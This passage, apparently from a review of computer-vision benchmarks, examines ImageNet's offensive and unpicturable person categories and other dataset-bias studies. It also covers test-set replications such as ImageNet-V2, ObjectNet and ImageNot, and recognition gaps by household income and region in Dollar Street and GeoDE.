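The best-known criticism of ImageNet's categories concerns people. The full collection had 2,832 categories of people, containing about 8% of all the images. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) found a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser", a woman in a bikini labelled "slattern", and a woman asleep on an aeroplane labelled "snob". There were also separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although the difference in rank does not show in a person's appearance.

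Crawford and Paglen argue that offensive labels are only part of the problem. Anyone who trains a model on a category such as "debtor" has to assume that debtors share something a camera can record. They compare this assumption with physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. They conclude that deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones won't easily fix the problem, because someone must still decide what the pictures mean.

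Crawford and Paglen trained a program, *ImageNet Roulette*, on the person categories alone and let the public upload photographs to it. Its insults came from those categories by design, so it showed what the labels contained but gave no evidence about ordinary ImageNet models. Most of those models use the 1,000 contest classes, only three of which are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The argument about hidden essences is also much stronger for "debtor" than for "apple", and they accept that some nouns are more concrete than others.

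*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that ImageNet's makers began a review in September 2018 and stopped downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. In the first of three tests of the person categories, 12 graduate students from four countries flagged any label that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or that could offend if misapplied, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. In the second, paid online workers rated how easily each remaining label brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and a label needed an average of at least 4 to pass.

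| Result of the review | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Acceptable, but too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Passed both tests | 158 | 133,697 |

The first row supports Crawford and Paglen's choice of examples, since more than half of the categories failed on that ground alone. The second test is less convincing. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although the only evidence of it in a photograph is that the person is female. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. As Yang and colleagues recognise, people give low ratings to words they do not know. This kind of test therefore favours words that its raters know.

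A network can also classify a category accurately when the category itself is flawed. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 of the inoffensive categories, and it correctly classified 89% of the images in "ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times. Many of those images showed ancient artefacts, which are easy to tell from photographs of people.

The third test was for balance. Workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 100 pictures from each of 139 surviving categories, and found that some groups were scarce. The team removed nothing for imbalance. It planned a web tool that would let a researcher ask for, say, equal numbers of men and women among "programmers". The tool would match the numbers by leaving out pictures of the larger group, without adding any of the smaller one.

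The revised dataset came out in March 2021. According to the notice on the ImageNet website (2021), the 1,000 contest classes did not change and 2,702 other categories were removed, though the counts in the review add up to 2,674. The contest classes still include "bridegroom", which the networks in Shankar's study often failed to recognise in Indian photographs. Yang and colleagues themselves wondered whether the category was too full of cultural assumptions to keep.

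In The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals as a first step but doubted how far such "technical de-biasing" could go. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found "friend" and "stranger" among the 158 surviving categories, although no picture can show whose friend a person is. Every picture under "rapper" was of a Black man. More than 25,000 images from deleted categories were still in the dataset under other labels. For example, some images once labeled "cover girl" were now labeled "G-string".

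The revision also had little effect on practice. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 published models trained on the full ImageNet. Twenty had been trained since the revised version appeared, but only one had used it. Most of the others were trained on Google's or Microsoft's in-house copies of the old dataset, or on the old release.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Other datasets took their categories from WordNet with even less checking. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University built 80 Million Tiny Images by searching the web for WordNet's nouns. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) found racial slurs among the dataset's categories. Nearly 2,000 images had the N-word as their label, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and others had labels such as "child molester".

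The creators apologised in the summer of 2020, took the dataset offline permanently and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed the automatic use of WordNet and said they would not try to clean the dataset because it was too large and its images, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small for people to be sure of finding everything offensive. The same categories remained in other collections. Prabhu and Birhane found that a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that the ImageNet team had rejected.

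### Stoves, toothbrushes and dish soap

Ordinary nouns cause more difficulty than offensive labels for a model that has to recognise things in people's homes. The word "stove" can mean a gas range, a clay stove or a metal box of burning charcoal. These look so different that a model trained on gas ranges has learned little that helps it recognise a clay stove. But the label is right for all three, so training on more pictures of clay stoves could solve the problem.

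A chewing stick does the same job as a toothbrush but is a different object, so a worker asked whether it is a toothbrush has no good answer. A "no" leaves a household's way of cleaning teeth out of the dataset, and a "yes" mislabels the stick. Adding more pictures of toothbrushes would not help. The same problem arises with dish soap where people scour their dishes with ashes. The ashes belong with soap if objects are grouped by use, and with the remains of a fire if they are grouped by material.

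Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs labelled with income, has this fault too, even though its makers set out to include poor homes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that it files clay pots and cool boxes under "refrigerator". A model that labels a clay pot "pot" is therefore marked wrong. Some of the errors recorded for poor homes may come from the dataset's labels rather than the model.

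### Labelling by function

Nwatu and colleagues propose to label objects by what people use them for. They started with Dollar Street's 38,479 images and 270 of its topics. GPT-4o wrote a description of each topic's function, so that "bed" became "an object that provides a place to sleep". A second model wrote a caption for each photograph, and GPT-4 picked out the object in the caption that served the function. A photograph filed under "bed" might then also have the label "straw mat". The researchers wrote 1,458 of the object names by hand, including those the software had failed to identify. Twenty-one people in seven countries checked a sample of the functions and approved 90% of them.

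In a count made with GPT-4o, an average of 38% of images showed an object that did not match the original topic. Some of these mismatches may be captioning software errors.

From these labels the team assembled the atlas, a public list of 367 pairs of function and object, each with at least one published source, usually an ethnography. It covers 46 functions and 288 objects. Charcoal, for example, appears both as a fuel and as a tooth cleaner. The researchers then looked for the 100 rarest objects in the class lists of seven well-known datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes included 8 of them, GeoDE's 40 classes included none, and 34 were in none of the seven lists. Some gaps do not concern poor homes, such as the missing bladeless fans and laundry pods, and a few arise only because the lists use different words for the same object.

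To test whether function labels help a model, the researchers used CLIP to search Dollar Street, once with each topic's name and once with its function. For a topic with 100 photographs, CLIP picks the 100 that best match the written prompt, and its recall is the share of those that belong to the topic. Searching by function instead of name shrank the difference in recall between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points. With SigLIP 2, a newer model, the difference shrank by 11 points.

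CLIP's overall recall fell when prompts described what an object does instead of naming it. More things provide heat for cooking than are called stoves, but only photographs under the original topic appear to have counted as correct, so the vaguer prompt made the search harder. When the prompt described an object that cleans dishes and utensils, CLIP returned cooking utensils, which counted as errors.

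A smaller gap between rich and poor homes is therefore weak evidence of better recognition here. If recall dropped from 60% to 45% for rich homes and from 40% to 30% for poor ones, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15 even though recognition got worse for both. Function prompts found some stoves, couches and water sources in poor homes that prompts using the objects' names had missed, but they made the results worse overall, which accounts for part of the smaller gap.

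Nwatu and colleagues got a better result by combining the name and the function, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils". Recall rose markedly for poorer homes and fell slightly for richer ones. This looks like an improvement in recognition, and it must have come from the wording, because nobody had retrained CLIP. CLIP could evidently match more of the photographs from poor homes than it had when given only the names. Tests of recognition across incomes can measure how large the remaining gap is and how it varies by country.

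Function labels also leave out information. A program that checks kitchens for fire risks has to distinguish an open fire from an electric hob, but the label "provides heat for cooking" covers both. The retrieval tests do not show whether a model can make that distinction. The atlas records both the object's name and its function, which is more useful than either label alone.

### Does comparison need a fixed list?

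One practical argument for keeping the existing categories is that models can be compared only if they are tested on the same ones. A researcher who changes the categories can no longer compare new results with earlier ones. Luccioni and Crawford found so many versions of ImageNet in use that they consider comparisons between the models trained on them unreliable. Volkov and colleagues likewise warn against comparing scores on their new labels directly with scores on the old ones, because under the new labels a model gets credit for naming any of the labelled objects in a picture.

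But a fixed list does not guarantee a good comparison. In Volkov and colleagues' figures, EfficientNetV2, a network trained on labelled images, scores slightly higher than a large SigLIP 2 model on the original labels, by 87.1% to 86.7%. On the new labels for the same 48,114 pictures, SigLIP 2 leads by 89.0% to 88.2%. The old labels had allowed consistent comparisons for more than a decade, but they now seem to have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

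Comparison requires everyone to use the same list at the same time and say which version it is. Researchers can keep an old answer key for continuity and also score the same predictions against a new one, as Volkov and colleagues did.

Measuring the gaps between countries also requires a common list of classes. If Malawi and the United States each had their own classes, nobody could tell whether a lower score in Malawi came from the model or from a harder set of classes. But the common list can include categories other than the nouns that suit American homes. For example, "cleaning teeth" is as fixed a category as "toothbrush", and it applies in both countries.

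## How far results on ImageNet hold on other collections of images

Models usually score lower on other collections of images than on ImageNet, often by ten percentage points or more. A model that is right 85% of the time on ImageNet might be right only 75% of the time on other pictures. The ranking of models has held up much better, though mainly among models that learned from the same data. If two such models score 85% and 80% on ImageNet, the first will probably also do better on other pictures.

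### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

If two datasets were fair samples of the visual world, nobody could tell which of them a picture came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this by training a simple classifier to name the source of pictures from 12 datasets, including ImageNet, using 1,000 pictures from each. It named the right dataset for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

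Some of these datasets had different purposes, such as street scenes or single objects, which made the game easier. The researchers therefore repeated it using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and an older dataset, Caltech101, mostly showed cars from the side.

Later web-scale datasets are much larger and more varied, but they proved even easier to tell apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a neural network on a million pictures each from DataComp, Conceptual Captions and YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. The network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, against 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples without a time limit, averaged 45.4%. With ImageNet in place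 of DataComp, the network reached 92.7%.

As a check, Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three parts and trained a network to tell them apart. It did no better than chance on new pictures, so success with the real datasets must come from differences between them. To find out whether these were differences in content, the researchers blurred the datasets' pictures, added noise or shrank them. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, the network identified the right dataset 68.4% of the time. The researchers concluded that it relied on more than technical traces such as compression marks.

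### Picture size as a giveaway

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that conclusion. They were struck by another of Liu and He's results, in which a network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers scored 72.4%, far above the human researchers. A network that small seemed unlikely to understand pictures better than people do.

Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute this to picture size. Most networks take pictures of one fixed size, so software resizes every picture, typically to 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size, and the typical size differs between datasets. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained on real pictures. The networks classified between 75% and 83% of the textures as DataComp. When the textures were 640 by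 640, a common size in Conceptual Captions, the networks classified about half as Conceptual Captions.

In another experiment, the researchers shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, which disturbs the traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Size therefore contributed to the original result, but the networks were still right about twice as often as chance.

To compare the datasets by content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to pictures of similar things. They grouped the lists into three clusters without using the datasets' names, then matched each cluster to a dataset so as to get the highest score. Only 47.0% of pictures were in the cluster matched to their dataset. The same method scored 81.8% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, so it can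 find groups when they are distinct.

The 47.0% that Saleknia and Sabokrou call "near-chance" is almost 14 percentage points above chance, and they found that the remaining differences did concern content. The correctly sorted pictures from Conceptual Captions mostly showed people, clothes and interiors, those from DataComp showed products and logos, and those from YFCC showed scenery and streets. Clustering can also easily miss a difference between two datasets that contain the same kinds of picture in different proportions, because it puts kitchens with kitchens and beaches with beaches. A simple classifier that the team trained on the same lists of numbers, labelled with the datasets' names, was right 66.9% of the time. Some of that accuracy may again come from size, because the lists retain traces of it. It is therefore still uncertain how much of Liu and He's result reflects content.

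### Why similar datasets can have the same gaps

Even a perfect version of the game would not measure whether a dataset represents its target population. Suppose two datasets contribute equal numbers of pictures, and p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities of drawing picture x from each. The best possible guesser would then be right with probability

½ + ¼ Σ |p₁(x) − p₂(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible pictures. If the datasets have identical distributions, the sum is zero and the guesser is right half the time. The target population's distribution, q(x), appears nowhere in the formula. Both datasets could be equally far from it, in the same direction, and the guesser would still score 50%.

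Liu and He's random split of YFCC is an example of this. No network could distinguish the three parts, yet each part lacks whatever YFCC lacks. In a less artificial example, they tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets out of six, and the hardest three to tell apart were Conceptual Captions, DataComp and LAION, with 62.8% accuracy. Basu and colleagues found that these three collections (LAION in its reissued form) are concentrated on largely the same few countries.

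Torralba and Efros wrote that measuring a dataset's bias properly would require comparing it with the real visual world, but the comparison would need another dataset, which could be biased too. Photographers' habits can also affect every collection at once. For example, when Torralba and Efros searched Google for "mug", almost all the mugs had their handles on the right.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

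A more practical test is to train a model on one dataset and see how well it does on others. Torralba and Efros trained programs to find pictures of cars in six datasets. They scored each program by average precision, which measures how well it ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. A perfect score is 100.

| Trained on | Score on the same dataset | Average score on the other five |
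|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Caltech101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

On average, scores roughly halved when programs were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. The program trained on Caltech101 was almost perfect on Caltech101 and poor on the other datasets, so its high score came from the uniformity of Caltech101's images.

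Scores did not always fall on other datasets. The program trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the others, because two of them were very easy. A change in score from one dataset to another therefore depends on both how unfamiliar the new pictures are to the model and how hard they are for any model.

Torralba and Efros also estimated how much less useful a training picture is when the model is tested on another dataset. For finding cars in PASCAL VOC, one ImageNet picture was worth 0.40 of a PASCAL VOC picture, and one LabelMe picture was worth 0.26. A developer with 1,250 PASCAL pictures who wanted the modest gain that comes from ten times as much data would need about 50,000 LabelMe pictures.

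These programs predate the switch to neural networks, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current models. But Liu and He found the same pattern with modern methods. They pre-trained a network on each of six large datasets and measured its error on all six. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest error. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six had the lowest average error, although it was trained on no more pictures than the others.

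### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley made a new ImageNet test set, keeping it as close to the original as they could. They searched Flickr for the same 1,000 classes and used only photographs uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's. They gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk nearly the same task and instructions as before, and at least ten workers judged each picture.

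A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who judge that it belongs to its class. Recht and colleagues also had workers judge pictures from the original set, mixed in with the new ones. For each class, they chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, so did four of the ten new ones. They checked the results by hand and named the new set of 10,000 pictures ImageNet-V2.

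They tested more than 60 models, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most of them. The best model on the original test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. They estimated that the loss equaled about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. The first-place model fell to third, the fourth-place model rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

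Given the number of pictures, chance could explain only about one percentage point of the fall in accuracy. Another possible cause was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had used the same 50,000 pictures to choose between models for years, and might have picked methods that happened to suit those pictures. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after the most rounds of selection, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. The team acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a loss from overfitting that was the same for every model.

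Recht and colleagues suspected instead that the new pictures were slightly harder. They made two more test sets from the same candidates to see how much the choice of pictures mattered.

| How the team chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 |
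| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, but the models' average accuracy varies by about 14 points across the sets. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment. By this measure, the matched set should have been no harder than the original, so the 11.8-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained.

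### Lucky pictures

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall in accuracy to the way the pictures were matched. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. If eight of them accept a picture from ImageNet, it is probably at least that recognisable, because it has already passed one round of selection. A picture straight from a Flickr search is more likely to have reached the same score by chance, since most pictures there are less recognisable.

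The researchers compare this to sorting coins. If you flip each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keep only those that land heads every time, the ones you keep will have the same record as two-headed coins. But on the next ten flips, they will land heads about half the time.

They also worked out the effect in a simplified model. There, n workers judge each picture, and the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. ImageNet's frequencies follow a similar curve, shifted upwards. After matching, a share of the new test set is still distributed like the unselected Flickr pictures:

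(α + β) / (n + α + β)

When α and β are both 2, that share is 4/14, or 29%, for ten workers and 9% for forty. It reaches zero only with an unlimited number of workers.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the new pictures were less recognisable. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point fall they measured remained unexplained.

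Most of the fall therefore came from harder pictures, and only a small part can reflect overfitting or some other difference. This is reassuring about the models, but it also means that a score on ImageNet depends heavily on how readily online workers recognised its pictures. If those workers rejected unfamiliar objects from other countries, ImageNet-V2 can't reveal it, because its pictures come from the same website and passed the same kind of check.

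In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet by searching LAION's captions, without anyone looking at the pictures to decide which ones to keep. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the rebuilt version. The researchers explain that a caption contains much less information than a picture, so selecting by caption keeps much of the variety that people remove when they judge the pictures themselves. They think this supports an old suspicion that ImageNet's pictures are stereotypical and overly simple.

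### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to show objects outside their usual surroundings. Photographs of chairs on the web mostly show them upright, from the front and in a room with a table, and a model can score well on ImageNet by relying on those clues. To remove the clues, the researchers paid people to photograph objects in their own homes with randomly assigned rotations, backgrounds and camera viewpoints, so a chair might be photographed on its side in a bathroom.

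ObjectNet contains 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Its creators published no matching training set and forbid anyone to train a model on the pictures. In some respects the test is easier than ImageNet, because most of the objects are centred and unobstructed. Even so, models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the shared classes than on ImageNet. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap stayed large.

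Part of this gap came from the test's design, because a photograph taken at home usually shows several objects and ObjectNet labels only one. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a re-analysis, reports that networks scored about 10 points higher than in the original results when they received only the part of the picture inside a box around the labelled object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports a gain of 20 to 30 points when the same software processed cropped and full pictures, but that software did worse than the original on full pictures, which makes the gain look larger. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement from cropping. Even if cropping added 25 points to the best original results, they would still fall short of ImageNet scores.

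Cropping has the opposite effect on ImageNet's own pictures. When Volkov and colleagues cut out all 96,051 objects they had boxed in the validation set, accuracy fell by about a third for two leading models trained on ImageNet labels, and by less for models that handle both text and images. Many of the crops are small, and the first two models had learned from whole pictures, so unfamiliar framing may account for much of the drop. But the result also fits Barbu and colleagues' suspicion that typical surroundings help a model.

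Models trained on other data have since closed much of the gap on ObjectNet. In 2021, OpenAI compared CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, with ResNet-101, which was. Both were right 76.2% of the time on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. Image recognition models can therefore do much better on ObjectNet than earlier ones did, and the earlier low scores may have had a lot to do with learning from ImageNet. ObjectNet's instructions varied rotation, background and viewpoint, but not the country or the household's income, so the test still leaves out much of what makes homes differ.

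### Accuracy on a line

The results on ImageNet-V2 were regular enough to predict. When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new accuracy against its old one, the points lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For a model that scores 80% on the original test, the formula gives 68.6%. The researchers found a similar line when they rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10. One CIFAR-10 network had been trained to withstand pictures subtly altered to fool it. It too fell almost exactly on the line, so this training gave it no advantage on the new photographs.

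Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose every picture has a difficulty τ, which follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every model has a skill s. The probability that the model gets the picture right is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is an S-shaped curve (the cumulative normal distribution) that rises from 0 to 1 as skill exceeds difficulty. Averaged over all the pictures, the model's accuracy is then

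accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A new test set has its own μ and σ, but the model's skill stays the same. Applying the inverse curve, Φ⁻¹, to the accuracies on both tests therefore gives a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Here u depends on how much the pictures in each test vary in difficulty, and v is negative if the new pictures are harder on average. Harder pictures lower every model's score but don't change how the models rank.

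On this scale, AlexNet fell from 0.16 to −0.15 and the best model from 0.95 to 0.59, which are drops of about the same size. AlexNet lost more in percentage points (12.5 against 10.7), mostly because the S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle. This difference is not good evidence that difficult pictures affect the better model less.

The explanation assumes that all models find the same pictures hard. This is plausible for models that learned from the same data, as nearly all of those in the experiment did, but much less plausible for models that learned from different data. The line fails to predict the scores of such models. For a model with ResNet-101's ImageNet score of 76.2%, the line predicts 64.4% on ImageNet-V2, and OpenAI measured 64.3% for ResNet-101. CLIP, with the same ImageNet score, reached 70.1%, nearly six points above the line.

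Models trained on different data can even rank in the opposite order on ImageNet and on other collections, as the SigLIP models trained by Pouget and colleagues did. Their English-only model scored highest on ImageNet but did worst on household objects from around the world.

### ImageNot

ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet both use ImageNet's classes, and most of the models tested on them had been trained on ImageNet's pictures. The models might have kept their ranking only because of these similarities. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore built *ImageNot*, a dataset with the same number of classes as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. They wanted to know whether researchers would have developed the same networks if the field had adopted another test in 2012.

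ImageNot has 1,000 pictures for each of 1,000 classes. Each class is a WordNet noun that is not an ImageNet class, such as "cleats" or "batter". No person checked the labels. A text-only language model compared LAION's captions with the dictionary definition of each noun, and the researchers kept the pictures whose captions matched best. A network trained to tell ImageNet's pictures from ImageNot's was right 97% of the time.

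Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to some of the strongest designs of the early 2020s. To avoid steering the results towards the order they expected, they decided in advance how many settings to try and allowed every design the same number. The nine designs ranked in the same order by accuracy as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best network was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both.

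An exact match probably involved some luck, since several of the designs are nearly equal in accuracy. When the researchers trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, the margins of error overlapped for most of the best ones. Salaudeen and Hardt also mention an exception in earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained networks from scratch on several smaller, older datasets. On some of these, including Caltech101, the ranking did not fully match the one on ImageNet, although accuracy still correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy.

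Networks pre-trained on ImageNet did better on CIFAR-10 after further training than those pre-trained on ImageNot, probably because ImageNot's labels contain more errors. A dataset can therefore lead to a correct ranking of designs and still be worse for pre-training.

ImageNot's classes are English nouns, like ImageNet's, and its pictures come from LAION, so it is probably no more balanced by country than ImageNet. The experiment is good evidence that a better model design remains better when the objects in the pictures change, but it did not test whether the same is true for pictures from different homes.

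It also compared designs by training each from scratch on the dataset used to test it. Most developers instead start from a pre-trained network, which carries over what it has already learned. The networks that kept their order in these experiments had different designs but the same training data. CLIP and the SigLIP models departed from the expected pattern because their training data differed. An ImageNet ranking is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing a design but a poor one for choosing training data.

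Even when models rank in the same order on a new collection of images as on ImageNet, the best one may be wrong much more often. For example, two models might score 85% and 80% on ImageNet, but 55% and 50% on photographs from Malawian homes. The better model would still rank first, but it would get 45% of the photographs wrong, and only a test on photographs from those homes would reveal this.

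## Recognition accuracy by country and household income

Researchers mostly use two collections of photographs, Dollar Street and GeoDE, to test how well a model works in different homes. Dollar Street records each household's income, and GeoDE has roughly equal numbers of pictures from six world regions. Models have done worse on Dollar Street's poorer homes than on its richer ones, and worse on GeoDE's pictures from Africa than on those from Europe. The size of these gaps depends heavily on how researchers compare a model's answers with the labels.

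### The making of Dollar Street

Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, began collecting the photographs in 2014 to show how people live at different incomes. It used household surveys to decide what kinds of families its photographers should look for. The photographers, some professional and some volunteers, approached families directly, often with a local helper. They spent up to a day in each home photographing items from a fixed list, such as the stove, the toilet and the toothbrushes. Families received no money, though a photographer could offer a small gift such as a family portrait.

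In *The Dollar Street Dataset* (2022), Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues prepared the collection for machine learning. Their version has 38,479 pictures of 289 topics from 404 homes in 63 countries, including homes without internet access, which could hardly have supplied pictures to a web-scale dataset. Monthly incomes range from about $27 to $19,671. These figures are estimates of what each adult consumes, based on what the household reported and adjusted for local prices. They include goods the family produces itself, such as home-grown rice.

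Dollar Street covers many ways of living, but it does not sample countries in proportion to their population. It has more pictures from Colombia than from China, and none from Australia. A model's average accuracy on Dollar Street is therefore not an estimate of its accuracy for the world's population.

### Six recognition systems in 2019

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, ran the first large test of this kind, using an earlier version of Dollar Street that covered 264 homes in 54 countries. They removed abstract topics such as "most loved item", leaving 117 topics. They tested the image-recognition services that Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft were selling in February 2019, along with one network trained on public data. Each system gave its five best guesses for each picture. People then looked at the picture and decided whether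 any of the guesses matched Dollar Street's label.

All six systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. The gap between countries was larger. Accuracy in the United States was 15 to 20 points higher than in Somalia or Burkina Faso according to the paper's introduction, and about 15 points higher according to its results section.

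All the judges lived in the United States, so they may have misjudged some answers about unfamiliar objects. DeVries and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that this had very little effect.

### Matching household items to ImageNet's classes

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested seven network designs trained on ImageNet. These networks can output only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the team had to match each topic to a correct class. Software suggested classes with similar names and people corrected the list, which produced matches for 96 topics. As in the 2019 test, a network was counted as right if the correct class was among its top five predictions.

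| Monthly income | Average accuracy of the seven networks (%) |
|---|---|
| $27–200 | 18.0 |
| $200–684 | 34.1 |
| $685–1,997 | 44.7 |
| $1,998–19,671 | 57.4 |

The gap of 39.4 points is about four times the one DeVries and colleagues found, although they compared more extreme incomes. The networks were different, but much of the increase probably comes from how the dataset's categories were matched to ImageNet's. The dataset's *Supplementary Materials* (2022) lists all the matches. Some are exact, such as "wall clock", and others are poor, such as "ceiling" with "tile roof" and "medication" with "medicine cabinet".

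Several matches assume a well-equipped home. The correct answer is "washing machine" for "washing clothes", "dishwasher" for "doing dishes", and "soap dispenser" for hand soap. If a family washes its clothes in a bucket and the network answers "bucket", it is marked wrong even though it recognised the object. Such errors in the matching affect poor homes most, so the 39-point gap overstates how much worse the networks are at recognising objects in those homes. The human judges in the 2019 test could be more flexible, and the 10-point gap they found is probably a better guide to recognition, at least for the systems they tested.

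### Asking people to photograph objects

For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people, through the company Appen, to photograph 40 kinds of object. They might ask a worker for photographs of three different bags, for example. Each picture had to be new and well lit, with the object in full view and filling at least a quarter of the frame. Appen's staff checked every submission. The 61,940 pictures cost $1.08 each, more than it costs to gather and label pictures from the web.

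Asking people for photographs of particular objects, as GeoDE did, brings in pictures of ordinary things that a web search would rarely find. People tend to put a photograph online because it shows something interesting, and few would upload one of their dustbin. Researchers can also decide how many pictures to request from each region. The stoves in GeoDE look more used than those in ImageNet, which Ramaswamy and colleagues take as a sign of realism.

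They tested CLIP and a simple classifier trained on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

| Region | ImageNet classifier (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9 | 85.8 |
| West Asia | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| Americas | 68.6 | 84.4 |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| East Asia | 63.3 | 79.9 |
| Africa | 62.7 | 78.7 |

Both models were about 7 points less accurate in Africa than in Europe. The gaps between regions were much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised more than 88% of fences in Europe, but 60% in Africa and 59% in Southeast Asia. It recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. It also tended to label houses in Asia as religious buildings.

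With 40 objects and six regions, chance alone would produce some large differences in accuracy, so the team repeatedly shuffled the pictures between regions to measure this variation. Under a strict threshold that corrected for testing many objects, 21 of the 40 still had at least one region where accuracy differed from the average by more than chance would explain.

GeoDE probably understates the gap between rich and poor homes. Every worker needed a phone that could run Appen's app, and most of the African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Workers sent in too few pictures of stoves until the team defined a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction", which leaves out charcoal and wood stoves. GeoDE does not record income, so nobody can check how many poor homes it includes.

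### Four reasons for a wrong answer

A model learns to recognise a stove from the stoves in its training pictures, and it can fail to recognise one in a new picture for several reasons.

The object itself may look different, as with a clay stove and a gas range. DeVries and colleagues note that dish soap also varies a great deal in appearance. They also searched Flickr for the same things in English and Hindi and got visibly different pictures.

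The object may also be in an unfamiliar setting, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

A third possibility is that the object's features are hard to see in the photograph. The room may be dark, or the stove may be partly behind a pot or too small in the frame.

Finally, the label may be a poor match for the object, as with the clay pots that Dollar Street files under "refrigerator".

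*GeoNet*, a dataset for studying how models adapt to new places, describes the first two causes as design shift and context shift. Both change p(x | y), the kinds of picture that belong to a class. *GeoNet* also describes a change in p(y), because some objects are more common in one place than another. A poor match between label and object is closer to concept shift, because the disagreement is about which label the picture should have.

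### Which causes matter most at low incomes

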